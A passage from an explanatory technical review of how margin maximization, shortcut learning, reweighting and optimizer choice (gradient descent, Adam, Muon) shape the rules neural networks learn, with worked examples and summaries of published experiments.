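With small starting weights, the answer changes before the network has learned much, but with large ones, no practical training run would reach the change. Moroshko and colleagues prove that with D layers, the early behaviour ends when the loss is around e raised to a negative multiple of αᴰ, where α is the scale of the starting weights. In their simulations, which used only three training examples, a network with starting weights of 1 got close to the final direction only once the loss had fallen to about 10⁻⁴³⁴. With starting weights of 100, the loss had to fall to about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰ before the network even left the early direction. More layers or smaller starting weights let the network approach the final direction at a higher loss, although a network that starts very near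 zero can take a long time to begin learning.

They conclude that at ordinary losses and starting sizes, the behaviour is somewhere between the two extremes, so both directions are worth calculating. If the two directions agree about a separating input, as with (2, −1), the prediction doesn't depend on how far training gets between them, but if they disagree, the margin theorem alone is not enough to predict the outcome.

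Nobody can calculate the final direction this way for larger networks, but researchers can check whether a network is moving as the theory predicts. *Position* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) suggests tracking the normalized margin in the last hidden layer after the training error reaches zero, and checking whether the final classifier turns toward the support vector machine for that layer's features. This test takes the features as given, but the features that the earlier layers learn may determine the rule.

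### Predicting the features a network learns for modular addition

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, used the largest margin to predict which features a network learns. Their main task was modular addition. The network receives two numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime, and must give the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 71, 50 + 30 gives 9. Nanda and others had already found that a small transformer does this with waves, as if adding angles around a circle, and Morwani and colleagues wanted to explain why.

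The analysed network has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit has three lists of p weights, called u, v and w, and a subscript marks the entry for a particular number. When the input numbers are a and b, the unit adds (u_a + v_b)²w_c to the score of each possible answer c.

Networks of this type can solve the task without any waves. Morwani and colleagues describe one that works as a lookup table, with two units for each pair of numbers, arranged so that they cancel out on every other pair. Their theorem shows that the largest-margin solution looks very different. It applies to networks with at least 4(p − 1) hidden units and makes two predictions:

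- In every active unit, each of the three lists is a single cosine wave, and all three waves have the same frequency.
- The network as a whole uses every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2.

The waves work because squaring the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b produces, among other terms, a wave in a + b. The output weights multiply this by a wave in c, and suitable combinations of units cancel the unwanted terms. This leaves cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) for each frequency k, and this cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. One frequency alone gives a poor margin, since with p = 71 and k = 1 the answers next to the right one score 0.996. But when all 35 frequencies contribute equally, the right answer scores 35 and every wrong answer scores exactly −0.5.

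### How the proof works

The margin is hard to maximize directly because it depends on the worst training example and the highest-scoring wrong answer, and both can change whenever the weights change. Morwani and colleagues replace them with an average over all examples and all wrong answers. This average is never smaller than the margin, so its largest possible value is an upper limit on the margin. Because the average is also a sum over hidden units, the researchers can find the best form for one unit at a time.

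Any list of p numbers is a sum of waves of different frequencies. For a single unit, the average margin is a sum over frequencies, and each term multiplies the strengths of that frequency in u, v and w. The sum of the squared strengths has a fixed limit. If a unit splits that amount equally between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of √2 and each product of three strengths falls by a factor of 2.83, so the two products add up to only 71% of what a single frequency would give. The units with the largest average margin therefore use a single frequency.

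The last step is to combine such units into a network in which every example has the same margin and all the wrong answers tie. In that network, the averages equal the worst cases, so its true margin reaches the upper limit. Any other network that reaches this limit can contain only single-frequency units. Every frequency has to appear because the wrong answers would not all tie if any were missing.

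### What the trained networks did

The researchers then trained networks with 500 hidden units on addition with p = 71, for 40,000 steps of gradient descent. They doubled the step size ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2, to compensate for the vanishing gradient. They measured how concentrated each unit was by the share of its input weights' power (squared strength) at its strongest frequency. These shares varied randomly before training. Afterwards they were almost exactly 1 for every unit, all the frequencies were represented by roughly equal numbers of units, and the margin had approached the theoretical maximum.

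In a network with ReLU units and ordinary weight decay, which the theorem does not cover, the shares clustered around 0.9, so the units were nearly single waves. The same method gave correct predictions for some other algebraic tasks. In one of them, the answer depends on only a few of the input bits, and the theory predicts that each active unit gives the irrelevant bits zero weight and the relevant ones weights of equal size.

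This prediction is much more detailed than most theories of deep learning can offer, and the trained networks matched it closely. The theorem uses an unusual measure of the size of the weights, the sum of the cubes of the lengths of the units' weight vectors. The match relied partly on the training procedure, because the researchers added a small penalty on this measure to the loss. A general theorem links such penalties to the largest margin, but it concerns the best possible solution as the penalty goes to zero and does not guarantee that gradient descent will find it. The experiments show that gradient descent came close. They are weaker evidence that training avoids the lookup table, because the table needs 10,082 hidden units when p = 71 and would not have fitted into a network with 500.

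The method also needed a task that the researchers understood completely. They could guess that all examples should count equally because the addition table is symmetric. Adding 1 to both a and the answer turns the table into itself, so no pair of numbers is harder than any other. The theorem assumes that the training set contains the whole table, so there are no separating inputs and no new questions to answer. The theory predicts only how a network computes its answers. If some pairs are missing from training, the symmetry generally breaks, and the remaining examples may no longer count equally. For photographs or ordinary text, researchers have neither a complete list of inputs nor a known symmetry.

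## When the largest margin favours a shortcut, and how to correct it

The margin depends only on where the training examples lie, not on which rule developers want. Recording colour as ±3 made the largest-margin classifier rely mostly on colour, although shape also fitted every example. The largest margin can favour a shortcut even when the shortcut gets some training examples wrong and another feature gets them all right.

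### A shortcut that beats a perfect feature

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, built an artificial dataset to show this. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and consists of 300 numbers. One number is a stable feature, which always equals the label. Another is a shortcut, equal to +10 or −10, whose sign matches the label in about 90% of the training examples. The other 298 are random noise. The stable feature alone is enough to classify every example correctly, in both the training data and new data.

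After 50,000 epochs of training on 1,000 examples, a linear classifier classified all of them correctly, with a loss of around 10⁻⁹. Its accuracy was below 40% on 1,000 new examples in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. Among the new examples where the shortcut disagreed with the label, it classified only about 30% correctly.

The shortcut predicts the wrong label for about 100 training examples, called the exceptions, and the classifier fitted these by memorising their noise. The two candidate rules are to use the stable feature, or to use the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. These rules disagree on new exceptions because the classifier has not memorised their noise.

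Memorising the exceptions can give a larger margin, which means shorter weights that still give every example a score of at least 1. The stable feature alone needs a weight of 1. The shortcut needs only 0.1, because its values are ten times as large, but the exceptions then score −1 and need another 2 from the noise. With enough noise columns, small weights can add this. Each example's noise forms a long pattern that is nearly perpendicular to the others, so weights along an exception's pattern raise its score a lot and hardly affect the rest.

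A simplified calculation shows when the shortcut takes over. Suppose the noise patterns are exactly perpendicular and each has a squared length of m, the number of noise columns. Let the shortcut contribute s to the score of an ordinary example and the stable feature 1 − s. An exception then gets 1 − 2s from the two features and needs 2s from the noise. With 100 exceptions, the squared length of the weights is

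(1 − s)² + (s/10)² + 100(2s)²/m,

which is smallest at s = 1/(1.01 + 400/m).

| Noise columns | From stable feature | From shortcut | Margin (stable feature alone: 1) | Average score of a new exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 298 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1.3 | +0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.9 | −0.42 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 4.6 | −0.90 |

Once there are about four noise columns for each exception, the shortcut contributes more than the stable feature, and the classifier gets most new exceptions wrong.

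Real noise patterns overlap a little, so memorising takes larger weights. Puli and colleagues prove a theorem that allows for this overlap. It covers n training examples with k exceptions, where k is less than a tenth of n. If the shortcut's values are large enough and each example has at least C·k·log(3n) numbers, for some constant C, the largest-margin classifier almost certainly relies more on the shortcut than on the stable feature. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

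Puli and colleagues' experiment may not meet this condition, though. With 100 exceptions among 1,000 examples, k·log(3n) is about 800, so 300 numbers are enough only if C is below about 0.37. The simplified calculation also gives the stable feature the larger share at 298 noise columns, before counting the penalty from overlaps. They attribute the result to the largest margin, but the classifier may have been far from the largest margin after 50,000 epochs.

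### One simple feature against 249 complex ones

An older explanation for shortcuts is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify by it. A linear feature needs one piece, while a "5-slab" feature, in which the classes alternate across five regions, needs four.

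Networks with 2,000 hidden units, trained on data with one linear feature and 249 more complex 5-slab features, used only the linear feature, even though each feature was enough to determine the label. Shuffling the values of all 249 complex features made no difference to how well the networks told the classes apart, while shuffling the linear feature reduced them to guessing. Networks reached 100% accuracy with the complex features when the linear feature was missing, so the complex features were not too hard to learn.

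The same thing happened with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks ignored the photograph, although one of them could get 95.4% accuracy from photographs alone. In another experiment, the linear feature could classify only 95% of examples correctly, while each complex feature could classify all of them. The networks still relied on the linear feature and got about 5% of the test examples wrong. Combining several networks didn't help, and neither did adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered inputs.

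The margin explanation does not easily account for these results. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, a classifier that used all the features would have had a much larger margin than one that used a single feature, but the networks learned simpler classifiers with smaller margins.

### Learned first, or favoured at the end?

Puli and colleagues reply that simplicity bias describes only early training and doesn't explain why a network fails to learn a more predictive feature later. It also can't explain their example, where both features are linear.

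The two accounts are easier to reconcile in deep networks, where the margin theorem guarantees only a KKT point. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) analyses a network with two hidden units, trained on data in which every example has a mirror image with the opposite label. The network converges to a KKT point where both units line up with the largest-margin linear classifier, so training can end at a simple rule as well as pass through one.

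Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, find that both early and late training matter. They prove that when a two-layer network starts from very small weights, its important units soon cluster around a few directions, however many units it has. For one family of datasets, and under an assumption they checked by experiment, the network later loses all but these early features. They also trained an image network on digits stacked above photographs, with each digit always paired with the same class of photograph. They then fitted new classifiers on features from different stages of training to recognise the photographs when the digits were random. Accuracy was about 8 percentage points lower with features from epoch 256 than from epoch 64.

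*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) separates the two causes more cleanly. It starts with a case in which the largest-margin classifier gives the shortcut no weight. The stable feature and the shortcut are each +1 or −1, with no noise, and the shortcut usually matches the label. If their weights are w₁ and w₂, an ordinary example scores w₁ + w₂, and an exception, where the shortcut is wrong, scores w₁ − w₂. The smallest weight vector that brings both scores to at least 1 has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. This holds even if the training data contain only one exception.

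Real data differ because some examples are harder to separate than others, and a larger set usually contains more hard ones. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier of handwritten digits needed weights with a larger norm as the training set grew. Fitting only the few exceptions with the stable features therefore takes a much smaller norm than fitting everything with them. The solution with the smallest norm uses the shortcut for the majority and the stable features mainly for the exceptions. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew.

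The ratio r is the length needed for the exceptions divided by the length needed for all the examples. If the shortcut is ±1, its weight provably lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. With r = 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8, so reversing the shortcut lowers a score by at least 1.6, enough to turn a score of 1 negative. As r approaches 1, the weight must approach zero.

The other cause is a statistical skew, which comes from the number of exceptions and affects even the noiseless example. Suppose the shortcut is right 90% of the time. At first, every example pushes equally hard on the weights, so the shortcut's weight grows. It stops growing when the pushes from the two groups cancel out, which for an exponential loss means

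0.9e^(−w₂) = 0.1e^(w₂), or w₂ = ½ log 9 ≈ 1.1.

Gradient descent never removes the shortcut's weight, w₂. The stable feature's weight, w₁, keeps growing roughly as log t, so w₂ shrinks relative to it, but very slowly. With a step size of 1, w₂ is about 17% of w₁ after a thousand steps and 8% after a million. By then, reversing the shortcut's sign doesn't change the answer, but a shortcut with 13 times its usual strength could.

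To test for this in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues copied the majority examples until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Copying adds no new points, so it leaves the largest margin unchanged. Yet the networks relied more on the shortcut, on both handwritten digits and photographs. If only the endpoint of training mattered, copying would have made no difference, so this is good evidence that the route to the endpoint also matters.

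Puli and colleagues object that a nonzero weight on the shortcut may be harmless, and give an example where the classifier still gets everything right. They prove a stronger result: the largest-margin classifier gets at most half of new exceptions to the shortcut right. The dispute affects which correction to choose. Stopping early can help when training converges to a bad classifier, but with a statistical skew the classifier relies on the shortcut most at the start of training.

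### Losses that stop rewarding larger margins

Cross-entropy always falls when a score rises, so training can leave some examples with much larger scores than others. Puli and colleagues propose "margin control" losses, which start to rise once a score is large enough and so push all the scores toward the same value. The simplest version, an existing method called spectral decoupling, adds a multiple of the squared score to the cross-entropy. Another version replaces each score m with m(1 − σ(m/T)), where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and T is a constant. The replacement peaks at 0.278T, when m is about 1.28T.

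In the linear example, a classifier that relies on the shortcut gives ordinary examples high scores and exceptions low ones, so requiring equal scores rules it out. If there are more examples than weights, the only linear classifier that gives every example the same positive score uses the stable feature alone.

The researchers tested margin control on three standard datasets. In Waterbirds, the background is a shortcut for the type of bird. In CelebA, gender is a shortcut for hair colour, and in CivilComments, mentions of certain demographic groups are a shortcut for whether a comment is toxic. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and shortcut. "Labelled" means the researchers had shortcut labels for the data they used to choose training settings and decide when to stop training.

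| Dataset | Ordinary training, labelled | Spectral decoupling, labelled | Ordinary training, unlabelled | Spectral decoupling, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 80.5% | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 81.4% | 57.5% | 70.3% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 69.9% | 60.7% | 67.8% |

The other three margin-control losses also beat ordinary training on every dataset. Each figure averages only two seeds, but the unlabelled results are especially useful because developers often don't know what the shortcut is.

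Tuning ordinary training may give part of the improvement without a new loss. On CelebA, the result of ordinary training changed by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and weight decay. The best run used large values of both and stopped at epoch 13, when the two groups had similar losses. Puli and colleagues think these settings kept the margins from growing, much as their new losses do.

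Margin control works only if the training data contains some exceptions to the shortcut. If every circle is red and every square is blue, any choice of weights gives all the training examples the same score, so requiring equal scores does not separate shape from colour.

### Whitening the features

Another correction changes the inputs to a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the internal features of an existing network. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show why the largest-margin classifier tends to use features that vary a lot. Such a feature needs only a small weight to change the score, so using it adds little to the length of the weight vector. If the classifier's output varies by v along a direction where the data have variance λ, this adds v²/λ to the squared length. An ordinary penalty on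 the size of the weights also favours high-variance features.

Whitening removes this advantage by changing the coordinates so that the features are uncorrelated and every direction has a variance of 1. Rescaling each feature separately is not enough, because correlated features can still add up to a direction with a large variance. After whitening, the largest-margin classifier is the one with the smallest average squared score among those that give every example a score of at least 1. Whitening therefore discourages scores that are larger than necessary, as margin control does.

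Holstege and colleagues also work out the limit for simulated data much like Puli and colleagues' example. When the shortcut is right 90% of the time and is five times as large as the stable feature, their formula gives a typical contribution of 0.97 to the score from the stable feature and 0.02 from the shortcut.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of a linear probe by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where negation words are the shortcut. Whitening still made the probe rely less on high-variance features there, so the researchers suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature. Negation may also be useful for the task. The method assumes that the dominant features are the misleading ones, which isn't always true.

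Whitening can also magnify noise. If there are about as many features as examples, some directions have almost no variance in the training data, and stretching them to a variance of 1 makes random differences look important. The researchers reduced this by adjusting the estimated variances with a standard method. But if two features always agree in training, whitening can't separate them, because there is only one direction to rescale.

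### Changing the activation function

Simplicity bias also depends on the network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces ReLU with activation functions learned from data. Each function is a chain of about 50 short line segments with adjustable heights. An inner loop trains a network with the function fixed, and an outer loop adjusts the function to improve the network's accuracy on validation data. The researchers then train new networks from scratch with the finished function.

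An experiment on shortcuts used images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, both of which predicted one of ten classes. A ReLU network relied on the digit, and its accuracy was no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. The researchers then changed the network's design directly by learning one activation function with validation data where only the photograph was informative, and another with data where only the digit was. The first function shifted the network toward using the photograph, and the second shifted it toward using the digit.

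Accuracy on the photographs still stayed below that of a network trained on photographs alone, and after enough further training the network went back to relying mostly on the digit. The method also needs validation data in which the two features disagree. A developer with such data already knows what the shortcut is and could add some of the examples to the training set.

### Why giving rare examples more weight often fails

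Importance weighting, the obvious correction, doesn't change the boundary with the largest margin. It multiplies each example's loss by a number to give rare groups more influence, but these multipliers don't appear in the largest-margin problem. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain that a multiplier of 3 is the same as including the example three times, which doesn't move the boundary. With an exponential loss, a multiplier of 256 has the same effect as lowering the example's score by log 256, or about 5.5. This matters when scores are around 5, but not when they are in the hundreds.

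Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found the same pattern in deep networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with multipliers that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. The multipliers had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear effect on how many test images the networks classified as dogs. Networks with different multipliers also classified most individual images the same way. The language model BERT took over 100 epochs to settle with the more extreme multipliers, although developers usually train it for only three or four. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained formally why the effect fades.

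Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the result to methods that change the multipliers during training, such as Group DRO, which keeps raising the multiplier of whichever group has the highest loss. Their argument for linear models with a squared loss does not rely on margins. Each training step adds a combination of the training examples to the weights. If the examples are linearly independent, only one such combination fits them all exactly, so the multipliers change the path of training but not the final weights. In a demonstration with five images of a 0 and one of a 1, ordinary training, importance weighting and Group DRO all converged to the same weights. Zhai and colleagues also proved that very wide networks give nearly the same answers on new inputs under these methods, provided that each example's multiplier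 settles at a value above zero.

### When re-weighting does work

These results describe training that fits every example and continues for a long time. Stopping early preserves some of the effect, although Byrd and Lipton leave open whether there is a principled way to choose when to stop. In their experiments, penalizing large weights also restored some of the effect, because the penalty stops the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, doesn't limit the weights this way and didn't restore the effect. Batch normalization also helped, for reasons that are unclear.

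Zhai and colleagues are less optimistic about penalties. They prove that a penalty substantially changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. A penalty can also increase a model's reliance on a shortcut. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied linear regression with a squared penalty on the weights. When there were enough examples to determine every weight, the model relied on the shortcut on average only if the penalty was applied. This reliance was still rising with the penalty at the strength that gave the lowest error on ordinary test data. Developers who tune the penalty on ordinary data may therefore make the problem worse.

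Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the exponential tail of cross-entropy. They instead use a loss that falls as 1/score, or another inverse power of the score, once the score is large. With a 1/score loss, if all the scores grow tenfold, every example's loss falls tenfold, so an example with a multiplier of 100 keeps its relative influence. For linear classifiers, they prove that the final direction depends on the multipliers and tends to give larger scores to examples with larger multipliers.

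They also analysed a dataset where one class is much rarer in training than in testing. The largest-margin classifier gets at least one in eight test examples wrong, while the new loss can bring the error close to zero with enough data. The multiplier has to be around the cube of the imbalance, so if one class is ten times as common as the other, the rarer class needs a multiplier of about 1,000 instead of the usual 10. In experiments with neural networks, the new loss improved test accuracy by up to 9 percentage points over cross-entropy with multipliers.

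Removing examples from the larger group is simpler, and it can change the largest-margin boundary because it may remove some of the points that determine that boundary. Byrd and Lipton found that removing images from one class had a clear effect on their networks, while multipliers meant to offset the resulting imbalance did not. But removing examples leaves the network with less data to learn from and, as Puli and colleagues point out, makes it more likely to overfit.

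## How the choice of optimizer changes the outcome

The corrections so far changed the loss, the features, the data or the network's design. Changing only the optimizer can also change the rule a network learns.

### Each way of measuring a step has its own margin

Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a step of a given length, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights. Steepest descent extends this idea to any measure of length, or norm. If we measure a step by the largest change to any single weight (the max norm), every weight can move by the full amount, so the best step moves them all equally far, each in the direction that lowers the loss. This is sign descent, which uses only the sign of each slope. If we measure a step by the sum of the absolute changes instead, the best step changes only the weight with the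 steepest slope, which gives coordinate descent.

Each norm also defines its own margin, the lowest training score divided by the norm of the weights. In the example with colour recorded as ±3, every training example scores w₁ + 3w₂, and the three methods favour different weights:

| Method | Norm of the weights | Direction with the largest margin | Score for (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | root of the sum of squares | (1, 3) | −1 |
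| Sign descent | largest absolute weight | (1, 1) | +1 |
| Coordinate descent | sum of absolute weights | (0, 1) | −1 |

Sign descent therefore reverses the prediction for the pale blue circle. Colour still has some influence, since a fully blue circle, (1, −3), scores −2.

More generally, let shape be ±1 and colour ±a. Colour then supplies a²/(1 + a²) of the training score under gradient descent and a/(1 + a) under sign descent. These shares are 90% and 75% when a = 3, and 10% and 25% when a = ⅓. If colour is the shortcut, sign descent relies on it less than gradient descent does when colour is the stronger feature (a > 1), and more when it is the weaker one (a < 1).

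Steepest descent was first proved to maximize the margin, measured in the method's own norm, for linear classifiers. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extended this to homogeneous networks trained with infinitely small steps. As with gradient descent, a smoothed version of the margin never falls once the loss is low enough, and if the direction of the weights converges, its limit is a KKT point of the margin-maximization problem.

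The proof shows why the norm has to match the method. Let ‖θ‖ be the norm of the weights, ℓ the loss, and g the speed at which the weights move, measured in the same norm. Steepest descent lowers the loss at the rate g². In a homogeneous network, with L defined as before, ‖θ‖g ≥ Lℓ log(1/ℓ). Therefore log(1/ℓ), which is close to the lowest score, grows at a relative rate of at least Lg/‖θ‖. Meanwhile ‖θ‖ grows at a relative rate of at most g/‖θ‖, so log(1/ℓ)/‖θ‖ᴸ cannot fall. If ‖θ‖ were measured in a different norm from g, it could grow faster than g, and the last step would fail.

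### What is proved about Adam and Muon

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its slope and one of its squared slope. It moves the weight by the first average divided by the square root of the second. When the slope changes slowly, its size cancels and only its sign remains, so each weight moves by about the same amount, similar to sign descent.

Muon treats the weights of each layer as a matrix, so each step is also a matrix. A step would usually stretch some directions more than others, but Muon adjusts it to stretch every direction it acts on equally. This is steepest descent when the size of a step is measured by its spectral norm, the most it can stretch any input.

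By 2025, researchers had shown that for linear classifiers, Adam maximizes the max-norm margin and Muon maximizes the spectral-norm margin. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* extends both results to deeper networks, where the direction of the weights converges to a KKT point of the corresponding margin-maximization problem. The proofs assume that this direction converges to one with a positive margin, that the learning rate falls quickly enough, and that the network is smooth, which excludes most ReLU networks. In an experiment with 2,048 handwritten digits, gradient descent, Muon and the sign-based methods each reached the largest value of the margin they were predicted to maximize, including on ReLU networks.

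AdamW, a version of Adam widely used for language models, applies weight decay separately from the adaptive step. Xie and Li proved in 2024 that if AdamW converges, the solution it reaches satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the loss under a limit on the size of the largest weight. In the two-feature example, both weights would rise to that limit, again giving the direction (1, 1).

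### Conditions that can undo the result

The learning rate matters more than the earlier theorems suggested. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) study deep linear networks, which have no ReLU or similar function. They prove that if such a network has more than two layers and the learning rate is constant, no single norm defines a margin that describes where Adam ends up for every dataset and every set of starting weights.

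In Adam's average of squared slopes, the influence of old values decays at a fixed rate. If the slopes shrink faster than that, the large slopes from early training dominate the average. The relative step sizes of the weights then freeze at values that depend on the early path, and Adam behaves like gradient descent with a separate fixed scale for each weight. The starting weights can therefore affect the final direction. In three-layer ReLU networks trained on 1,024 digits, a quickly falling learning rate gave the largest max-norm margin, while a constant one gave a small margin that kept shrinking.

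The two-feature example doesn't have this problem because the slope for colour is always three times the slope for shape. Adam's division cancels the factor of three, so both weights move by the same amount at every step.

The outcome of training with Adam depends on the stability constant ε, a small number, usually 10⁻⁸, that Adam adds to the denominator of its update to avoid dividing by zero. Late in training, the gradients become much smaller than ε, so Adam divides them all by nearly the same number and behaves like gradient descent. A linear classifier then converges to the direction with the largest Euclidean margin.

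Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long Adam takes to behave like gradient descent. If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, Adam's steps start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to (log 1/ε)². The number of steps needed to bring the classifier close to the ordinary largest-margin solution grows as a power of 1/ε. By the time the steps resemble gradient descent, the weights are already large, and they then grow only logarithmically. In experiments with ε = 10⁻¹¹, the steps came to differ from the gradient by only about 6%, yet about 83% of the gap between the two kinds of solution remained. The eventual change in the classifier can raise or lower accuracy on new data.

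Weight decay can make the change happen much sooner. Take the two-feature example with weights starting at zero, ε = 10⁻⁸ and a learning rate of 0.001. Without weight decay, a simplified Adam that keeps no running averages relabels the pale blue circle as a square only after about 10²² steps. With AdamW, the weights settle where the decay balances the push from the loss:

| Weight decay | Final weights | Score for (2, −1) | Score if ε were zero |
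|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (2.9, 5.5) | +0.3 | +10 |
| 0.01 | (2.3, 6.6) | −2.0 | +100 |

At the lower setting, the classifier's answer changes after roughly 100,000 steps, and a real run can easily last that long. A developer who used the max-norm theorem to predict this answer would get it wrong.

Batch size can also change which solution Adam reaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) gives datasets on which Adam, using one example per step, converges to the ordinary largest margin even without ε. Adam's average of squared slopes then depends on the size of each example's slope, so it can be large even when the slopes cancel out across the dataset. Signum, which is sign descent with a running average of the slopes, keeps its bias toward the largest max-norm margin at any batch size.

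Two networks that compute the same function can train differently. In a transformer, doubling the matrix that produces the attention queries and halving the one that produces the keys leaves every output unchanged. Kim (2026) proves in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* that standard optimizers train the two versions along different paths. When Kim rescaled such pairs of matrices in a partly trained language model with 124 million weights, the validation loss barely changed at first. After further training, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 3.78 higher than in the unaltered model. Predicting an outcome from the optimizer therefore also requires knowing how the network represents its function.

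### Which optimizer resists shortcuts better?

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that Adam resists shortcuts better than stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In one experiment, networks learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones and twos. Every zero had a red patch in the corner, and every other digit had a green patch. The researchers then swapped the colours, so a network that relied on the patch would get the answer wrong.

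They also used Shah and colleagues' images of a digit above a photograph. The photograph always determined the label, while the digit matched the label 95% of the time. For these images, the table gives accuracy on the worst-performing combination of digit and photograph.

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with swapped patch colours | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digit above photograph | 0.8% | 14.2% |
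| Same networks, digit blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Same networks, last layer refitted on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |

The networks trained with Adam did better on every test, but their worst-group accuracy of 14% means that they still relied mostly on the digit. The last row shows that networks trained with either optimizer had learned useful features of the photographs, more so with Adam, but that their final layers made little use of them. Adam also led to higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. Such comparisons also depend on how well researchers tune each optimizer, as Puli and colleagues' CelebA results showed.

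Vasudeva and colleagues support these results with a theorem about data in which one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two, so that the most accurate boundary is bent. In a two-layer network, gradient descent aligns every hidden unit with a single feature and produces a straight boundary, while sign descent uses both features and produces a bent one. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a loss that gives every example equal weight in the gradient throughout training. With cross-entropy, that is roughly true only at the start of training, so the theorem is more informative about the path training takes than about the largest-margin endpoint. Vasudeva and colleagues also caution that richer features are not always better.

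Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found that the better optimizer depends on the strength of the shortcut. As the shortcut, they added one pixel to each image of a digit, in a position that identified the digit. They trained image networks on these images with SGD or Muon, then tested the networks on digits without the pixel. SGD reached the higher peak accuracy when the training pixel was dim, and Muon did when it was bright.

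They also tested images where the pixel indicated a different digit from the one shown. With the pixel at its standard brightness, the SGD network ended up following the digit more often than the pixel, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. SGD also did better than Adam on these tests, although Vasudeva and colleagues' results would suggest the opposite.

The two papers are easier to reconcile if the coloured patches and the digits above photographs were strong shortcuts and the dim pixel was a weak one. In the two-feature calculation, sign descent likewise relies less than gradient descent on a strong shortcut and more on a weak one. The calculation is only an analogy, because the networks were not linear and Muon is not sign descent. Still, it suggests that a developer should measure how strong a shortcut is before choosing an optimizer to avoid it.

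The peak accuracies in the pixel experiment also describe the path of training, since a network can lose its peak accuracy if training continues. A developer would need images without the shortcut to know when to stop. Dragutinović and colleagues explain the path using two-layer linear networks that start from very small weights. Gradient descent learns the components of the task one at a time, and a component of strength s takes a time proportional to 1/s. Spectral gradient descent, a simplified Muon without momentum, learns all the components at the same speed and finishes each after a time proportional to √s. If one component is nine times as strong as another, gradient descent takes nine times as long to learn the weaker one, while the simplified Muon learns the weaker one in a third of the time it needs for the stronger one. Both methods eventually learn the whole task, so in this case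 the choice of optimizer changes what the network has learned only if training stops early.

### Shared structure that Muon misses

When the training data don't fully determine the task, a different training path can lead to a different endpoint. Dragutinović and colleagues show this with a task that resembles translation. The task has seven input formats, each with its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and seven output formats. Each format has its own layer of weights, and all the inputs pass through one shared layer in the middle. The networks trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output format.

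Two rules fit those 14 combinations. A network can convert every input into a common code, which also works for the other 35 combinations, or it can memorise each combination separately. The networks trained with SGD and with the simplified Muon both fitted the training data perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right answers on the unseen combinations, and its shared layer used about four directions, one for each number. The simplified Muon network failed on the unseen combinations, and its shared layer used many more directions. This is much stronger evidence than the pixel experiment that the optimizer affects where training ends, because more training on the same combinations would have almost no error left to correct in the simplified Muon network.

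The full version of Muon had a similar problem with a small transformer. The network learned to continue sequences of the numbers 1 to 8 arranged in a circle, moving forward by 1, 2 or 3 places or backward by 1 or 3. The test was to move backward by 2, as in 8, 6, 4, 2. The SGD network did this nearly as well as it moved forward by 2, while the Muon network did poorly. The Muon network used its two attention heads fairly evenly, whereas the SGD network relied mainly on one.

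Dragutinović and colleagues suggest that learning one thing at a time pushes a network to reuse what it has already learned. Changing the order of the training data did not help Muon, but controlling the order in which the weights learned did, which supports this explanation. They did not test large models, and they point out that nobody yet knows how to train large models stably with SGD, so switching to SGD may not be a practical fix for a language model.

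### Why similar losses do not settle the question

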